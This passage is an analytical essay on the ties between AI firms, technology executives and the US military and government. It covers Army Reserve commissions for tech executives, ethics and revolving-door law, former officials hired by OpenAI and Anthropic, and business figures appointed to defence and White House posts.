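The firms clearly wanted a place in government more than the fees. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA, 2025). In September it announced that xAI would charge each agency 42 cents for Grok (GSA, 2025). Each firm probably wanted officials to build their work around its product before a competitor's became available. OpenAI also made a separate agreement with US Cyber Command for training on its platform. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* records $3.5 million committed to that agreement in October 2025, more than the recorded commitment under OpenAI's $200 million agreement.

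The firms' needs from the Pentagon are harder to quantify. They want the production contracts that may follow, influence over how the government thinks about AI, and its goodwill on matters unrelated to defence. The Pentagon can also do a firm more harm than the loss of a contract would, as Anthropic found when officials tried to bar military contractors from using its models.

So small sums can create strong dependence, but in 2026 the balance of power shifted towards the Pentagon. It said that its May agreements would prevent "vendor lock", or being unable to leave a supplier. With several models on the classified networks, it can do without any one of them, though it relies increasingly on them as a group. The firms also came to depend more on each other's restraint, because a limit on military use is hard to keep once a competitor sells without it. One official told Axios that the fight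 with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three labs. OpenAI says that it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every lab, which would have given them all the same minimum terms. The Pentagon has not said whether the eight companies in May got the same terms.

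## Technology executives commissioned as Army Reserve officers

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its Reserve while they kept their corporate jobs. These appointments look more like an interlock, in which one person holds senior positions in two organisations at once, than any of the Pentagon's AI contracts do. Under a contract, the buyer and the seller keep separate staff.

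### Who joined and what they do

The Army named the new unit the Executive Innovation Corps, or Detachment 201, after the code a web server returns when it has created something. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes the members as part-time senior advisers whose example is meant to encourage other technology professionals to serve "without leaving their careers". General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, swore in the first four on June 13, 2025. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, who later joined OpenAI, swore in three more on June 10, 2026.

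| Officer | Commissioned | Civilian position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | 2025 | Chief technology officer, Palantir |
| Andrew Bosworth | 2025 | Chief technology officer, Meta |
| Kevin Weil | 2025 | Chief product officer, OpenAI |
| Bob McGrew | 2025 | Adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up; until November 2024 chief research officer, OpenAI |
| Dane Knecht | 2026 | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company |
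| Sam Pullara | 2026 | Managing director and chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures, an investment firm |
| Serkan Piantino | 2026 | The Army named only past posts: co-founder of Facebook AI Research and a vice president at Reddit |

Baker (2026), in *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*, notes that most officers need more than a decade to reach lieutenant colonel. A direct commission, which makes a civilian an officer without the usual career, is common for doctors, chaplains and veterinarians. A Miami Herald columnist critical of the new appointments traced the Army's power to make them to the 2019 defence authorisation act. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reports that the law allows direct commissions up to colonel, but that a colonel would need the Senate's approval. Lieutenant colonel was therefore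 the highest rank the Army could give these men on its own.

The duties are light. According to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026), each officer signs an eight-year Reserve contract and must serve at least 112 hours a year, or fourteen eight-hour days. Over eight years, the minimum comes to about five months of full-time work, and officers can do some of it remotely. They must pass annual fitness tests and qualify with a weapon, but they take a mix of online classes and training at Fort Benning instead of the standard six-week course. Military.com put the pay at roughly $10,000 a year. Sankar, who had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the year before, promised to give his pay to a charity for soldiers.

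It is harder to establish whom the executives report to. They are "individual mobilization augmentees", reservists who do not belong to a local unit. *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (Defense One, 2025) cites an Army official who said in July 2025 that each member would work out his own working days and supervision once he had a project. Asked what the projects were, the official replied, "There isn't an answer yet."

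A year later, the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credited the first four officers with influencing the analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own industrial base, and strategies for autonomous systems and drone defence. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that members had spent time with units in uniform, helped to place software developers with troops such as the 4th Infantry Division, and applied methods from self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots. Apart from a remark that Sankar had been useful on managing talent, officials did not say which officers had done which work. They also did not describe any advice that the Army had taken or turned down.

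The Army has since made this kind of entry easier. It says it has cut the time needed to commission an officer directly from more than eighteen months to about six, and it now also recruits people with three to five years in technology jobs as lieutenants and captains. The Navy is seeking technologists for its own Reserve innovation unit and plans to judge them partly on open-source software, patents and published research. For Detachment 201, the Army asks for at least ten years' experience and a record of growing organisations. Mills would have noticed that the Army picks the detachment's members for success in business.

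### What the conflict-of-interest rules cover

The main rule is a criminal statute, the U.S. Code's *§ 208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. Pentagon lawyers explain it for civilian consultants in the DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *An Ethics Guide for Special Government Employees, Including Consultants and Experts* (2024). An official has to stay out of a matter when three things are true:

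1. He would take part personally and substantially in his official role. Giving advice counts.
2. It is a "particular matter", such as a contract, that concerns specific parties or an identifiable group. Broad policy affecting a large and varied group does not count.
3. He has a financial interest in it, or his spouse, his minor child or a company he works for has one.

The executives in Detachment 201 don't have to sell their shares, a step that Mills called a ritual, but the law is meant to keep them out of decisions that affect their companies' finances. Selling every share wouldn't lift that restriction, because the law counts an employer's financial interest as the executive's own. There are exemptions, including one for stock worth up to $15,000, but Sankar owns too much to qualify for that one. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* puts his reported Palantir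 stock and options at more than $200 million. The Pentagon can also waive the rule, though its lawyers say it rarely does.

A second set of rules limits what these officers may do for their companies, and part-time service greatly affects how strict they are. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 202. Definitions*, a Reserve officer on active duty solely for training counts as a "special government employee", a category with looser restrictions. One who volunteers for more than 130 days of extended active duty counts as an ordinary officer. The Office of Government Ethics' *U.S. v. Baird, 29 F.3d 647 (D.C. Cir. 1994)* (1994) summarises an appeals court ruling that applied the 130-day threshold to a reservist who had exceeded it.

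An ordinary officer may not be paid to represent a company before the government. A special government employee may, unless he worked on the matter in his government role, or the matter is pending in the Pentagon and he has served there for more than sixty days in the past year. An executive who does the minimum 112 hours in half-days serves on only twenty-eight days. These statutes would let him advise the Army in uniform one week and ask it to buy his company's product the next, provided he had not worked on that purchase as an officer.

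The Department of Defense's ethics regulation, *Ethics and Standards of Conduct* (2024), also applies to reservists only when they are on duty, including at drills, or using their military positions. It has one advantage over the rules for civilian advisers, because an officer who breaks certain provisions can be punished under military law.

In June 2025 Military.com reported that the executives would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Pentagon. A year later an Army spokesperson, Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, told DefenseScoop that they were required to recuse themselves from anything affecting their financial interests. The apparent contradiction probably arises because an executive can stay out of a purchase as an officer and still work on the sale as an employee, so both reports may be accurate. The Army may also have tightened its rules after the criticism.

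Howard said that members file a financial disclosure form and take ethics training every year, that lawyers review each task, and that the law bars the officers from choosing vendors. In June 2026, the Army had not yet given the three new members any projects because it was still reviewing their forms, which suggests the review is more than a formality. But the forms are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare an officer's holdings with his tasks.

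Miller gave the clearest public example of a restriction, saying that Sankar "cannot deal with any program AI" in his Reserve role. This seems stricter than the statute requires. It is also odd, because the Army commissioned a leading seller of military AI software for his expertise and then had to keep him off the subject he knows best. McGrew faced a different limit under a 2022 law that keeps Pentagon personnel out of contracts and similar matters involving a former employer for two years. In his case, the law would have covered OpenAI until about November 2026.

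The unit's safeguards against conflicts of interest are weakest for general advice. Colonel Dave Butler, a spokesman for the Army's chief of staff, said in Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025) that the unit's work would not centre on established programmes or big purchases, and that there would be firewalls. Yet The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits* reported that members were expected to advise the Army on acquiring more commercial technology. Such advice may greatly benefit every company represented in the unit, even if it mentions no particular company or contract.

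### The Army's case and the objections to it

The Army's strongest argument is that it lacks people who have built large software systems and cannot wait for a war to find them. Even the critics mostly accept this. Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen Army and Pentagon officials, analysts and congressional aides, and found strong support for bringing senior technologists into uniform. Katherine Kuzminski, who studies military personnel at the Center for a New American Security, thought a war in the Pacific would require more such people, including some from outside software. She suggested learning from UPS and FedEx how to keep troops supplied.

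Nearly all of the same people disliked how the Army had handled it. Several warned that future deals with the executives' companies would look like favouritism and could damage relations with competing contractors. A national security adviser in Congress said he worried when "it isn't obvious what rich guys get out of something". Army spokesman Steve Warren answered that the new officers would make no purchasing decisions and that favouritism would defeat the Army's purpose of having companies compete. That is true of the Army as an institution, but a particular officer could still favour a wealthy colleague's company when it bids for his programme.

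The awards made so far show no obvious favouritism. The Pentagon listed OpenAI's agreement three days after Weil took his oath. The timing looks bad, but the Pentagon's AI office, not the Army, made the award, and negotiations must have begun well before then. Anthropic, Google and xAI had nobody in the unit, and each had an agreement with the same ceiling a month later.

The Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, asked the Pentagon's inspector general on July 1, 2025 to investigate the appointments. MeriTalk reported that the group's letter compared them to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox". The comparison goes too far for advisers who do not award contracts, and the group wrote before the Army had assigned any projects. Its better argument was that the executives have a financial interest in the Pentagon adopting AI, whoever supplies it. The Army's replies about purchasing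 and vendor selection do not address that objection.

The Next Web argues that the burden of proof now lies with the Army. This seems right, at least on disclosure, because only the Army knows who worked on what. The Army could publish each officer's tasks and recusals without revealing anyone's finances or important military secrets.

It is also unclear why these men need a uniform, since the Pentagon already appoints civilian consultants, who can serve up to 130 days a year and follow similar conflict-of-interest rules. Miller answered that the executives wanted to serve as soldiers, and that troops respond differently to someone who wears the uniform, gets dirty with them and can deploy. That is a reasonable argument for time with units in the field, but a weaker one for what Howard called "collaborative advisory and brainstorming sessions" with senior leaders, who meet civilians every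 day.

### William Knudsen and the wartime precedent

Butler said there was "plenty of precedent" for commissioning people like this, and that the Army used to do it during wars but was now doing it before one. The most famous example is William Knudsen, the president of General Motors. President Roosevelt brought him to Washington in 1940 to help organise arms production, and Knudsen gave up the presidency of the company. In 1941 he ran the Office of Production Management with Sidney Hillman, a union leader. Roosevelt replaced that office in January 1942, gave the top production job to Donald Nelson, formerly of the retailer Sears, and made Knudsen a lieutenant general.

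| | Knudsen from 1942 | Detachment 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Lieutenant general, four grades above lieutenant colonel | Lieutenant colonel |
| Authority | Director of production in the War Department | Advice, with no part in choosing suppliers |
| Outside employment | Had left the presidency of General Motors | Members may keep their corporate jobs |
| Time | Full-time war service | At least 112 hours a year |
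| Need | A world war, with industry converting to arms production | Preparation for a possible war in 2025; by June 2026 the war in Iran had also strained munitions stocks |

The "dollar-a-year men" of the Second World War are a closer precedent than Knudsen for an officer who keeps his corporate job, because Knudsen had given his up. These executives worked in the production agencies for a token government salary while their companies went on paying them. In 1942 a Senate committee under Harry Truman criticised the practice, arguing that such men would naturally think companies like their own were best able to do the work. This argument did not depend on the men being dishonest, and it is close to Mills's view of how honourable men come to serve the interests they know.

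But the dollar-a-year men were civilians. Members of Detachment 201 keep outside jobs, as those men did, and hold military commissions, as Knudsen did, but they have much less authority than he had. Knudsen's own career shows why military rank can be a poor guide to power, since he received his three stars as a consolation after Roosevelt had given the more powerful civilian job to someone else.

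### Whether an advisory rank is a command post

Only one of the seven, Weil, clearly worked for a frontier AI firm when the Army commissioned him. Bosworth would be a second if Meta counts as one, which is arguable because Meta trained large general-purpose models but was behind the leaders in June 2025. McGrew had already left OpenAI, and Thinking Machines Lab had not yet released a model. None of the 2026 group came from a frontier AI firm, and by then the Army was describing Weil as OpenAI's former chief product officer. The unit therefore ties the Army much more to the technology industry in general than to frontier AI firms.

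Five of the seven held senior corporate positions when they joined, so they fit the corporate half of the definition of an interlock well, but they fit the military half badly. A lieutenant colonel is senior in an ordinary unit, but inside the Pentagon that is often "the bare minimum rank to enter the room", according to Military.com. Warren said the executives were "not senior leaders". Nobody has reported that they command troops, control a budget or can block a decision. By Mills's standard their Army rank is not a command post, so on a strict count there is no interlock between the top of a frontier AI firm and the top of the Army.

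Rank may understate the importance of these men's Army posts, though. The Army's chief of staff does not usually swear in new lieutenant colonels, and few of them advise the Army's leaders on strategy. These men have that access because of the companies they help to run. They fit Mills's description of go-betweens better than his description of those at the top, although he had in mind lawyers and bankers who connected the hierarchies for a living, whereas these executives owe the Army fourteen days a year.

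A go-between can still have power if he changes what an institution's leaders think it needs, but no public case shows an officer from the unit doing this against resistance inside the Army. The Army's leaders also held some of the industry's views before any of the seven joined. In May 2025 Driscoll said he would count it a success if one of the big traditional arms contractors went out of business within two years and the others became stronger. By then Sankar's "Defense Reformation" website had become a talking point among defence technology companies, and the Army commissioned him the following month. This is some evidence of the common outlook that Mills described, but it suggests that the Army picked advisers who already agreed with its leaders, not that the advisers had persuaded them.

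## Former security officials who joined AI firms

The technology executives in the Army Reserve kept their company jobs and took on only a small government role, but more senior people have moved from government to AI firms. Since 2024 OpenAI has recruited a former director of the National Security Agency and a former Secretary of the Army, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have hired staff from the Pentagon and the White House. Nearly all of them left government first, so this is mostly a revolving door rather than an interlock. Whether they can still change government decisions depends partly on who holds office and partly on what the law lets them do.

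### The main moves, 2024–2026

Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker went from the Biden administration to OpenAI before Trump returned to office. According to the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence over the executive branch, Mulligan had been principal deputy assistant secretary of defence for special operations and low-intensity conflict, and Baker had served at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff (*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, 2026).

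At OpenAI, Mulligan leads the national security side of the government business, dealing with the agencies that use the models, and Baker heads national security policy, working on the company's positions. Fortune (2026) reported that both spoke at a staff meeting in February 2026 about OpenAI's talks with the Pentagon, and that one of them explained to employees why Anthropic's relationship with the government had broken down.

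General Paul Nakasone's move is closer to the pattern Mills described, since he is the only person in this section who clearly went from one command post to another. Until early 2024 he ran both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations on computer networks. That June he joined OpenAI's board and its new Safety and Security Committee, as Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) reported. Directors have real power because the board can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's had briefly done seven months earlier.

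When OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, the former head of US Cyber Command, to its board, it said he would help to protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military policy, replied that OpenAI should not use safety concerns to push through such an appointment. OpenAI's reason is believable, because foreign spies do want to steal its models, but Nakasone also knows the agencies that might buy them. No public evidence connects him to OpenAI's agreement with Cyber Command, which had plenty of reasons to try the technology without him.

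Anthropic recruited three former members of Biden's National Security Council staff, Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee. Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the council, became Anthropic's head of national security policy. He had worked on the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic publicly supports. He and Anthropic seem to have already agreed on at least one major issue, which is modest evidence of the common outlook Mills described.

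In 2025 Anthropic also set up a national security advisory council. Its members include Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, and David Cohen, who was twice a deputy director of the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Members of such a council can advise the company and introduce it to people they know, but they don't run it.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 comes closer to an interlock. He had designed and run the government's tests of advanced AI models at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation said he would also sit on its safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. According to fnnews (2026), a Korean financial news site, he remained a senior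 technical adviser to a safety office at Commerce. The site mentions steps to avoid conflicts of interest and a suspicion that AI companies recruit such people to influence regulation. His government role is advisory, so he doesn't hold two command posts, but he is involved on both sides of the government's testing of OpenAI's models.

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, the former Secretary of the Army, would become its Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization, a new position. He will advise on how AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity, with a focus on American allies, and help OpenAI's teams understand what security institutions need. As secretary, he pushed for cheap drones and for commercial software instead of custom-built systems, and he swore in three of the Army's technology executives.

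Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, notes that Driscoll had left after widely reported clashes with Defense Secretary Hegseth over promotions and the scale of the Pentagon's modernisation. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told her that OpenAI was continuing to hire significant officials to strengthen its relationship and its business with government. That may well be the aim, but Driscoll's recent falling-out with Hegseth makes him an odd choice to represent the company to the Pentagon.

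### What the count of Biden officials measures

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) covers the wider movement of officials into AI. On August 3, 2026, it listed 98 former senior Biden officials who had gone to the industry. On August 12, the group reported more than 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir. Andrea Beaty and her colleagues updated the list again on September 16.

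To compile it, they searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, then checked each career against professional biographies and government records. Such searches tend to miss people who keep their careers private, so the true number is probably higher.

The group defines AI companies very broadly, including chip manufacturers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and investment firms that back AI start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 36 people, or roughly a third of the list. Many of the officials did not work on security. One of OpenAI's recruits, Morgan Dwyer, had directed investments at the Commerce Department office that subsidised chip factories, and a former State Department official at Meta manages a child safety project. The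 figure of "100 officials" is therefore poor evidence of a merger between frontier AI firms and the military.

It is also unclear whether 100 is a lot. An American president fills about 4,000 political posts, so if everyone on the list had been a political appointee, they would make up about 2.5 per cent. The share of senior appointees would be higher, since many of the 4,000 posts are junior, and the list may include career officials. The tracker does not include the figures needed to judge whether 100 is unusual, such as how many of the same administration's officials went to banks or law firms, or how many officials joined technology companies after earlier presidencies.

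The list also covers only Biden's administration, so it can't show whether AI firms prefer Democrats. It leaves out Dean Ball, for example, who was a senior AI adviser in Trump's White House science office and joined OpenAI in 2026 to lead a team on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). The Revolving Door Project openly wants the next Democratic administration to keep the people it lists out of senior posts. This explains its choice of names but isn't a reason to doubt them, since anyone can check them.

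The Government Accountability Office (GAO) made a more thorough count of the traditional arms industry in 2021. It found that fourteen of the largest defence contractors employed 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials of the Pentagon in 2019, an average of about 123 each. OpenAI's 22 is far fewer, even though that count covers the whole executive branch. However, GAO included purchasing staff who were not especially senior, and did not limit itself to one party's appointees. The contractors are also much larger. Boeing had about 160,000 employees in 2019, while OpenAI has several thousand today, so OpenAI may have hired former officials just as heavily for its size.

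### What the law stops former officials from doing

American law mostly restricts whom former officials may contact and seldom restricts which jobs they may take. The main rules are in section 207 of the federal criminal code. A defence law passed in 2017 added limits on lobbying the Pentagon, and a procurement law covers people who handled large purchases.

| Restriction | Who must follow it | How long | What it leaves open |
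|---|---|---|---|
| No contacting the government for someone else about a contract, or another matter with specific parties, that the official worked on | All former officials | Permanently | Any new contract |
| The same, for matters that others handled under the official's authority in the last year of service | All former officials | Two years | Matters that other offices handled |
| No contacting the old department for someone else to seek official action of any kind | Senior civilians, generals and admirals | One year | Other departments, Congress, and advice given inside the firm |
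| No lobbying about Pentagon business, including preparing other people's lobbying | Three- and four-star officers and equivalent civilians; one year for lower-ranking generals | Two years | Contact with colonels and most career purchasing staff |
| No pay from a contractor | Officials with certain roles in awarding or managing its contracts above $10 million | One year | Most policy officials, who don't handle purchases |

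The restriction on pay also applies to prototype deals under other transaction agreements. It would not normally apply to someone like Baker or Chhabra, who worked on policy.

Nakasone could join OpenAI's board within months of retiring because none of these rules bars a retired general from becoming a director. His one-year ban ended early in 2025 and his two-year lobbying ban ended a year later, so he can now speak to the Pentagon for OpenAI on anything he did not handle himself. The one-year ban for Mulligan and Baker had ended before OpenAI made its classified deal in February 2026.

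Driscoll may not ask the Pentagon for anything on OpenAI's behalf until about September 2027, and the lobbying ban should last a year longer if a Secretary of the Army counts as equivalent to a senior general. But the rules on contact concern American officials, so he can talk to allied governments now. He can also explain the Army's needs to OpenAI's staff, as long as he doesn't reveal secrets or help to prepare lobbying. OpenAI's announcement describes these two duties. The company may have designed the role to fit the rules, or the match may be a coincidence.

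The most important thing the law still allows is advice inside the firm. A former official who is barred from calling his old office can still tell a colleague whom to call there, what that person worries about and when the budget closes. The 2017 law restricts some of this advice for the most senior Pentagon officials, but section 207 does not. Biden's appointees also signed a pledge that doubled the one-year ban and, for the first year, barred them from helping others make contacts they could not make themselves. Trump revoked the order behind that pledge on his first day back in office.

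The law is weaker still on what officials do before they leave. The conflict-of-interest statute that binds the Army's part-time officers also bars officials from working on matters that affect a firm with which they are negotiating a job. It does not apply to officials who only hope for an offer, or to broad policies such as Driscoll's preference for commercial software, which would help OpenAI along with hundreds of other companies. There is little reason to suspect that the prospect of a job shaped Driscoll's view, since he was already attacking the traditional contractors in May 2025, some eighteen months before OpenAI hired him. It would be much harder to tell with an official who began to favor such a policy only in his last few months in office.

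### Why the firms hire them

Critics usually say the firms hire former officials to buy influence. The Revolving Door Project argues that these hires help the industry get loose regulation and profitable contracts. By the group's figures, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and another $660,000 on outside lobbyists, while Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying and another $1.54 million on outside lobbyists. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog POGO, reports a further jump in the third quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties. Companies that spend this much on lobbying would presumably also pay to hire people whom officials already trust.

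However, neither the tracker nor the newsletter identifies a contract or a rule that one of these people changed. Anthropic, which had the second-largest group of Biden officials, fared worst with the Pentagon. On March 1, 2026, just after the Pentagon broke with the company, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks criticised it for hiring officials behind Biden's AI policy. The conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported his criticism approvingly.

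Hiring former Trump officials has also been risky for AI firms. In July 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued with Dean Ball, a former Trump official at OpenAI, about government restrictions on Chinese AI, and wrote that Ball overestimated his own IQ by about 40 points. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) suggested that the quarrel might bring OpenAI more scrutiny.

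These quarrels pose a difficulty for Mills's theory as well as for the critics. An elite that spans corporations, the military and the White House needs ties that survive a change of president, or at least a disagreement with a cabinet member. Many of the ties Anthropic acquired seem to have been to one party, and they became less useful when that party lost the White House. Nakasone is different, because Trump appointed him in 2018 and Biden kept him on.

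The firms may have hired Democrats under a Republican administration in case the Democrats return to power, while also keeping Republicans on the payroll. There is good evidence for such hedging. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) describes industry leaders preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at Trump's White House. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new state policy staff included a Republican from Meta and Jessica Schumer, an Obama administration official and daughter of the Democratic leader in the Senate. Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with links to Trump, and gave $250,000 to an association of Republican attorneys general. Hedging cannot explain the recruitment of Mulligan, Baker or Nakasone, because they joined OpenAI while Biden was still president.

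Many of the officials also needed work, because political appointees normally leave when the presidency changes parties, and Biden's left in January 2025. The Revolving Door Project concedes that the Trump administration's attacks on the civil service may have pushed out career officials too, but it argues that well-qualified people could have found jobs outside AI and lobbying. That is a fair criticism of the individuals' choices. The departures explain why so many experienced people were available at once, and they make the number who joined AI firms less suspicious, but they don't explain why the firms wanted them.

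The firms plainly needed security expertise for some jobs. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Constantin, citing a Financial Times investigation, says the company has also hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. It told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there. Former spies and investigators are the obvious people to hire for this work, which doesn't require contacts in the Pentagon.

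Security clearances are another practical reason for firms to hire former officials. Staff on classified projects need clearances, which only the government can grant, and a company can obtain one for an employee only if the government needs the work. A recent official may already have a clearance or be able to regain one quickly. OpenAI needs cleared staff because it promised the Pentagon that they would work alongside users.

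In other jobs, expertise is hard to separate from influence. OpenAI has advertised for a head of government cyber work, who would help public agencies use its models to defend their networks. That person would need to understand the agencies' problems, which would also help OpenAI sell to them. Mulligan's job has the same mixture. Critics are too harsh when they treat every such job as lobbying, though treating them all as technical would be too generous to the firms.

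None of these explanations fits Driscoll well. His break with Hegseth makes him less useful to OpenAI in dealing with the Pentagon's leaders, although he is a friend of Vice President J. D. Vance from law school. He had travelled around Europe to broker talks between Ukrainian and European officials on ending the war with Russia. His contacts from those talks may be more useful to OpenAI than his former office, because the company wants him to work with allies.

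The hiring can also weaken the government even if no former official asks for a favour. When Thomas Lind, head of policy at the White House cyber office, planned to leave in June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the administration as losing more of its technical expertise. Officials who can't judge a model have to rely on somebody who can, and in its 2025 agreements the Pentagon already asks the firms to forecast the risks of their own products. If the people best qualified to criticise those forecasts move to the firms, capture could follow even if everyone obeys the lobbying rules.

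## Investors and technology executives appointed to government posts

Appointments of businesspeople to government bear more directly on Mills's argument than former officials' moves to AI firms, because the appointees gain government authority while the former officials give it up. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has appointed investors and technology executives to posts that affect military AI. Only a few of them can make decisions alone, and almost none came from a frontier AI firm.

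### Who can decide

| Person | Came from | Post | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Feinberg | Cerberus Capital Management, a private equity firm he founded | Deputy Secretary of Defense | From March 2025; still there in October 2026 |
| Emil Michael | Uber, as chief business officer until 2017 | Under secretary for research and engineering, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer | From May 2025; apparently still there in October 2026 |
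| Michael Obadal | Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons | Under Secretary of the Army | From September 2025; still there in September 2026 |
| Michael Dodd | Venture capital, as an adviser | Assistant secretary for critical technologies | In post in August 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Scale AI, which prepares training data and sells AI to the military | Director of the White House science office | From 2025; still there in July 2026 |
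| David Sacks | Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm | White House adviser on AI and crypto | Until March 2026 |
| Sriram Krishnan | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | Until the end of June 2026 |
| Elon Musk | xAI and SpaceX, which he went on running | Leader of the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal staff | January to May 2025 |

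Feinberg clearly holds a command post. The deputy secretary runs the Pentagon's daily business and manages its budget, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Deputy Secretary of War*. In September 2026 Feinberg used that authority to order the removal of accounting, audit and compliance barriers for suppliers, according to the department's *Deputy Secretary of War Directs Actions to Foster One Strong Industrial Base*. His memo can change only the rules that the Pentagon controls, not laws. But no adviser could have issued it, and it gives ordinary suppliers some of the freedom that AI firms already had under other transaction agreements.

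Michael's authority is narrower but involves AI more directly. He directs the Pentagon's research and prototyping and oversees agencies such as DARPA, which funds high-risk military research. According to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, he also manages the department's dealings with AI firms. He became the public face of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

When Army secretary Dan Driscoll resigned at the end of August 2026, Obadal, the Army's second-ranking civilian, was next in line to act in his place. Trump instead chose Adam Telle, who oversaw the Army Corps of Engineers and had been his liaison to the Senate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump taps Army engineering official as acting secretary* (2026). The same week, Stone, Banco and Jeans (2026) reported in *White House reviews candidates to replace Hegseth deputy, sources say* that the White House was also considering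 replacements for Feinberg, though it had not decided to remove him. These episodes show that a businessman in one of these posts depends on the president as much as anyone else there, though they don't show the president resisting industry.

The White House advisers' power came from drafting policies that the president then adopted. They could not buy weapons or sign contracts. Sacks helped write the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and oversaw a national framework for AI in March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), and Kratsios worked on both. Krishnan helped broker deals that gave the government early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

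Sacks and his allies wanted federal rules to override state laws that burden AI companies. States and much of Congress disagreed, which makes this the kind of contested aim that Dahl's procedure requires. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge such state laws, but by July 2026 Congress had still not passed a full override. Sacks and his allies could draft the president's policy, but this had achieved only part of their aim.

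### Seats on advisory boards

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology attracted more attention than most of these appointments because its members are famous. In March 2026 Trump named thirteen, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz. The Revolving Door Project counts twelve of the thirteen as executives or venture capitalists with AI investments. The only university scientist is the physicist John Martinis. The American Institute of Physics describes the membership as a striking departure from the councils of earlier presidents. Trump left out Musk and Sam Altman, the heads of two frontier AI firms (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*).

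The council advises the president (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). Kratsios chairs it with Sacks, who moved there when he gave up his adviser's post. Sacks told an interviewer that he could now make recommendations on a wider range of technology, according to DL News' *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*. His new role is further from the drafting of orders than his old one.

Andreessen also sits on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's leaders on strategy and the shape of the armed forces. Hegseth disbanded the old board in April 2025 and appointed a new one in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer*. At least three of its fifteen members have close ties to defence technology: Andreessen; Theo Wold, a senior counselor at Palantir; and Blake Masters, a former executive at the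 private investment organisation of Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder. The chairman is a former trade representative and the vice chairman a former senator, so investors hardly run the board. But its subjects are closer than the science council's to what Mills considered major decisions.

Not every such board looks like this. In 2026 the Pentagon merged two committees into a 33-member Science, Technology and Innovation Board. Fifteen members have doctorates and eight are retired officers, according to the list in the U.S. Department of War's *Department of War Announces Second Round of Appointments* (2026). The board's first tasks call for fairly traditional technical advice, on a missile test site in the Pacific and on how the Pentagon delivers software.

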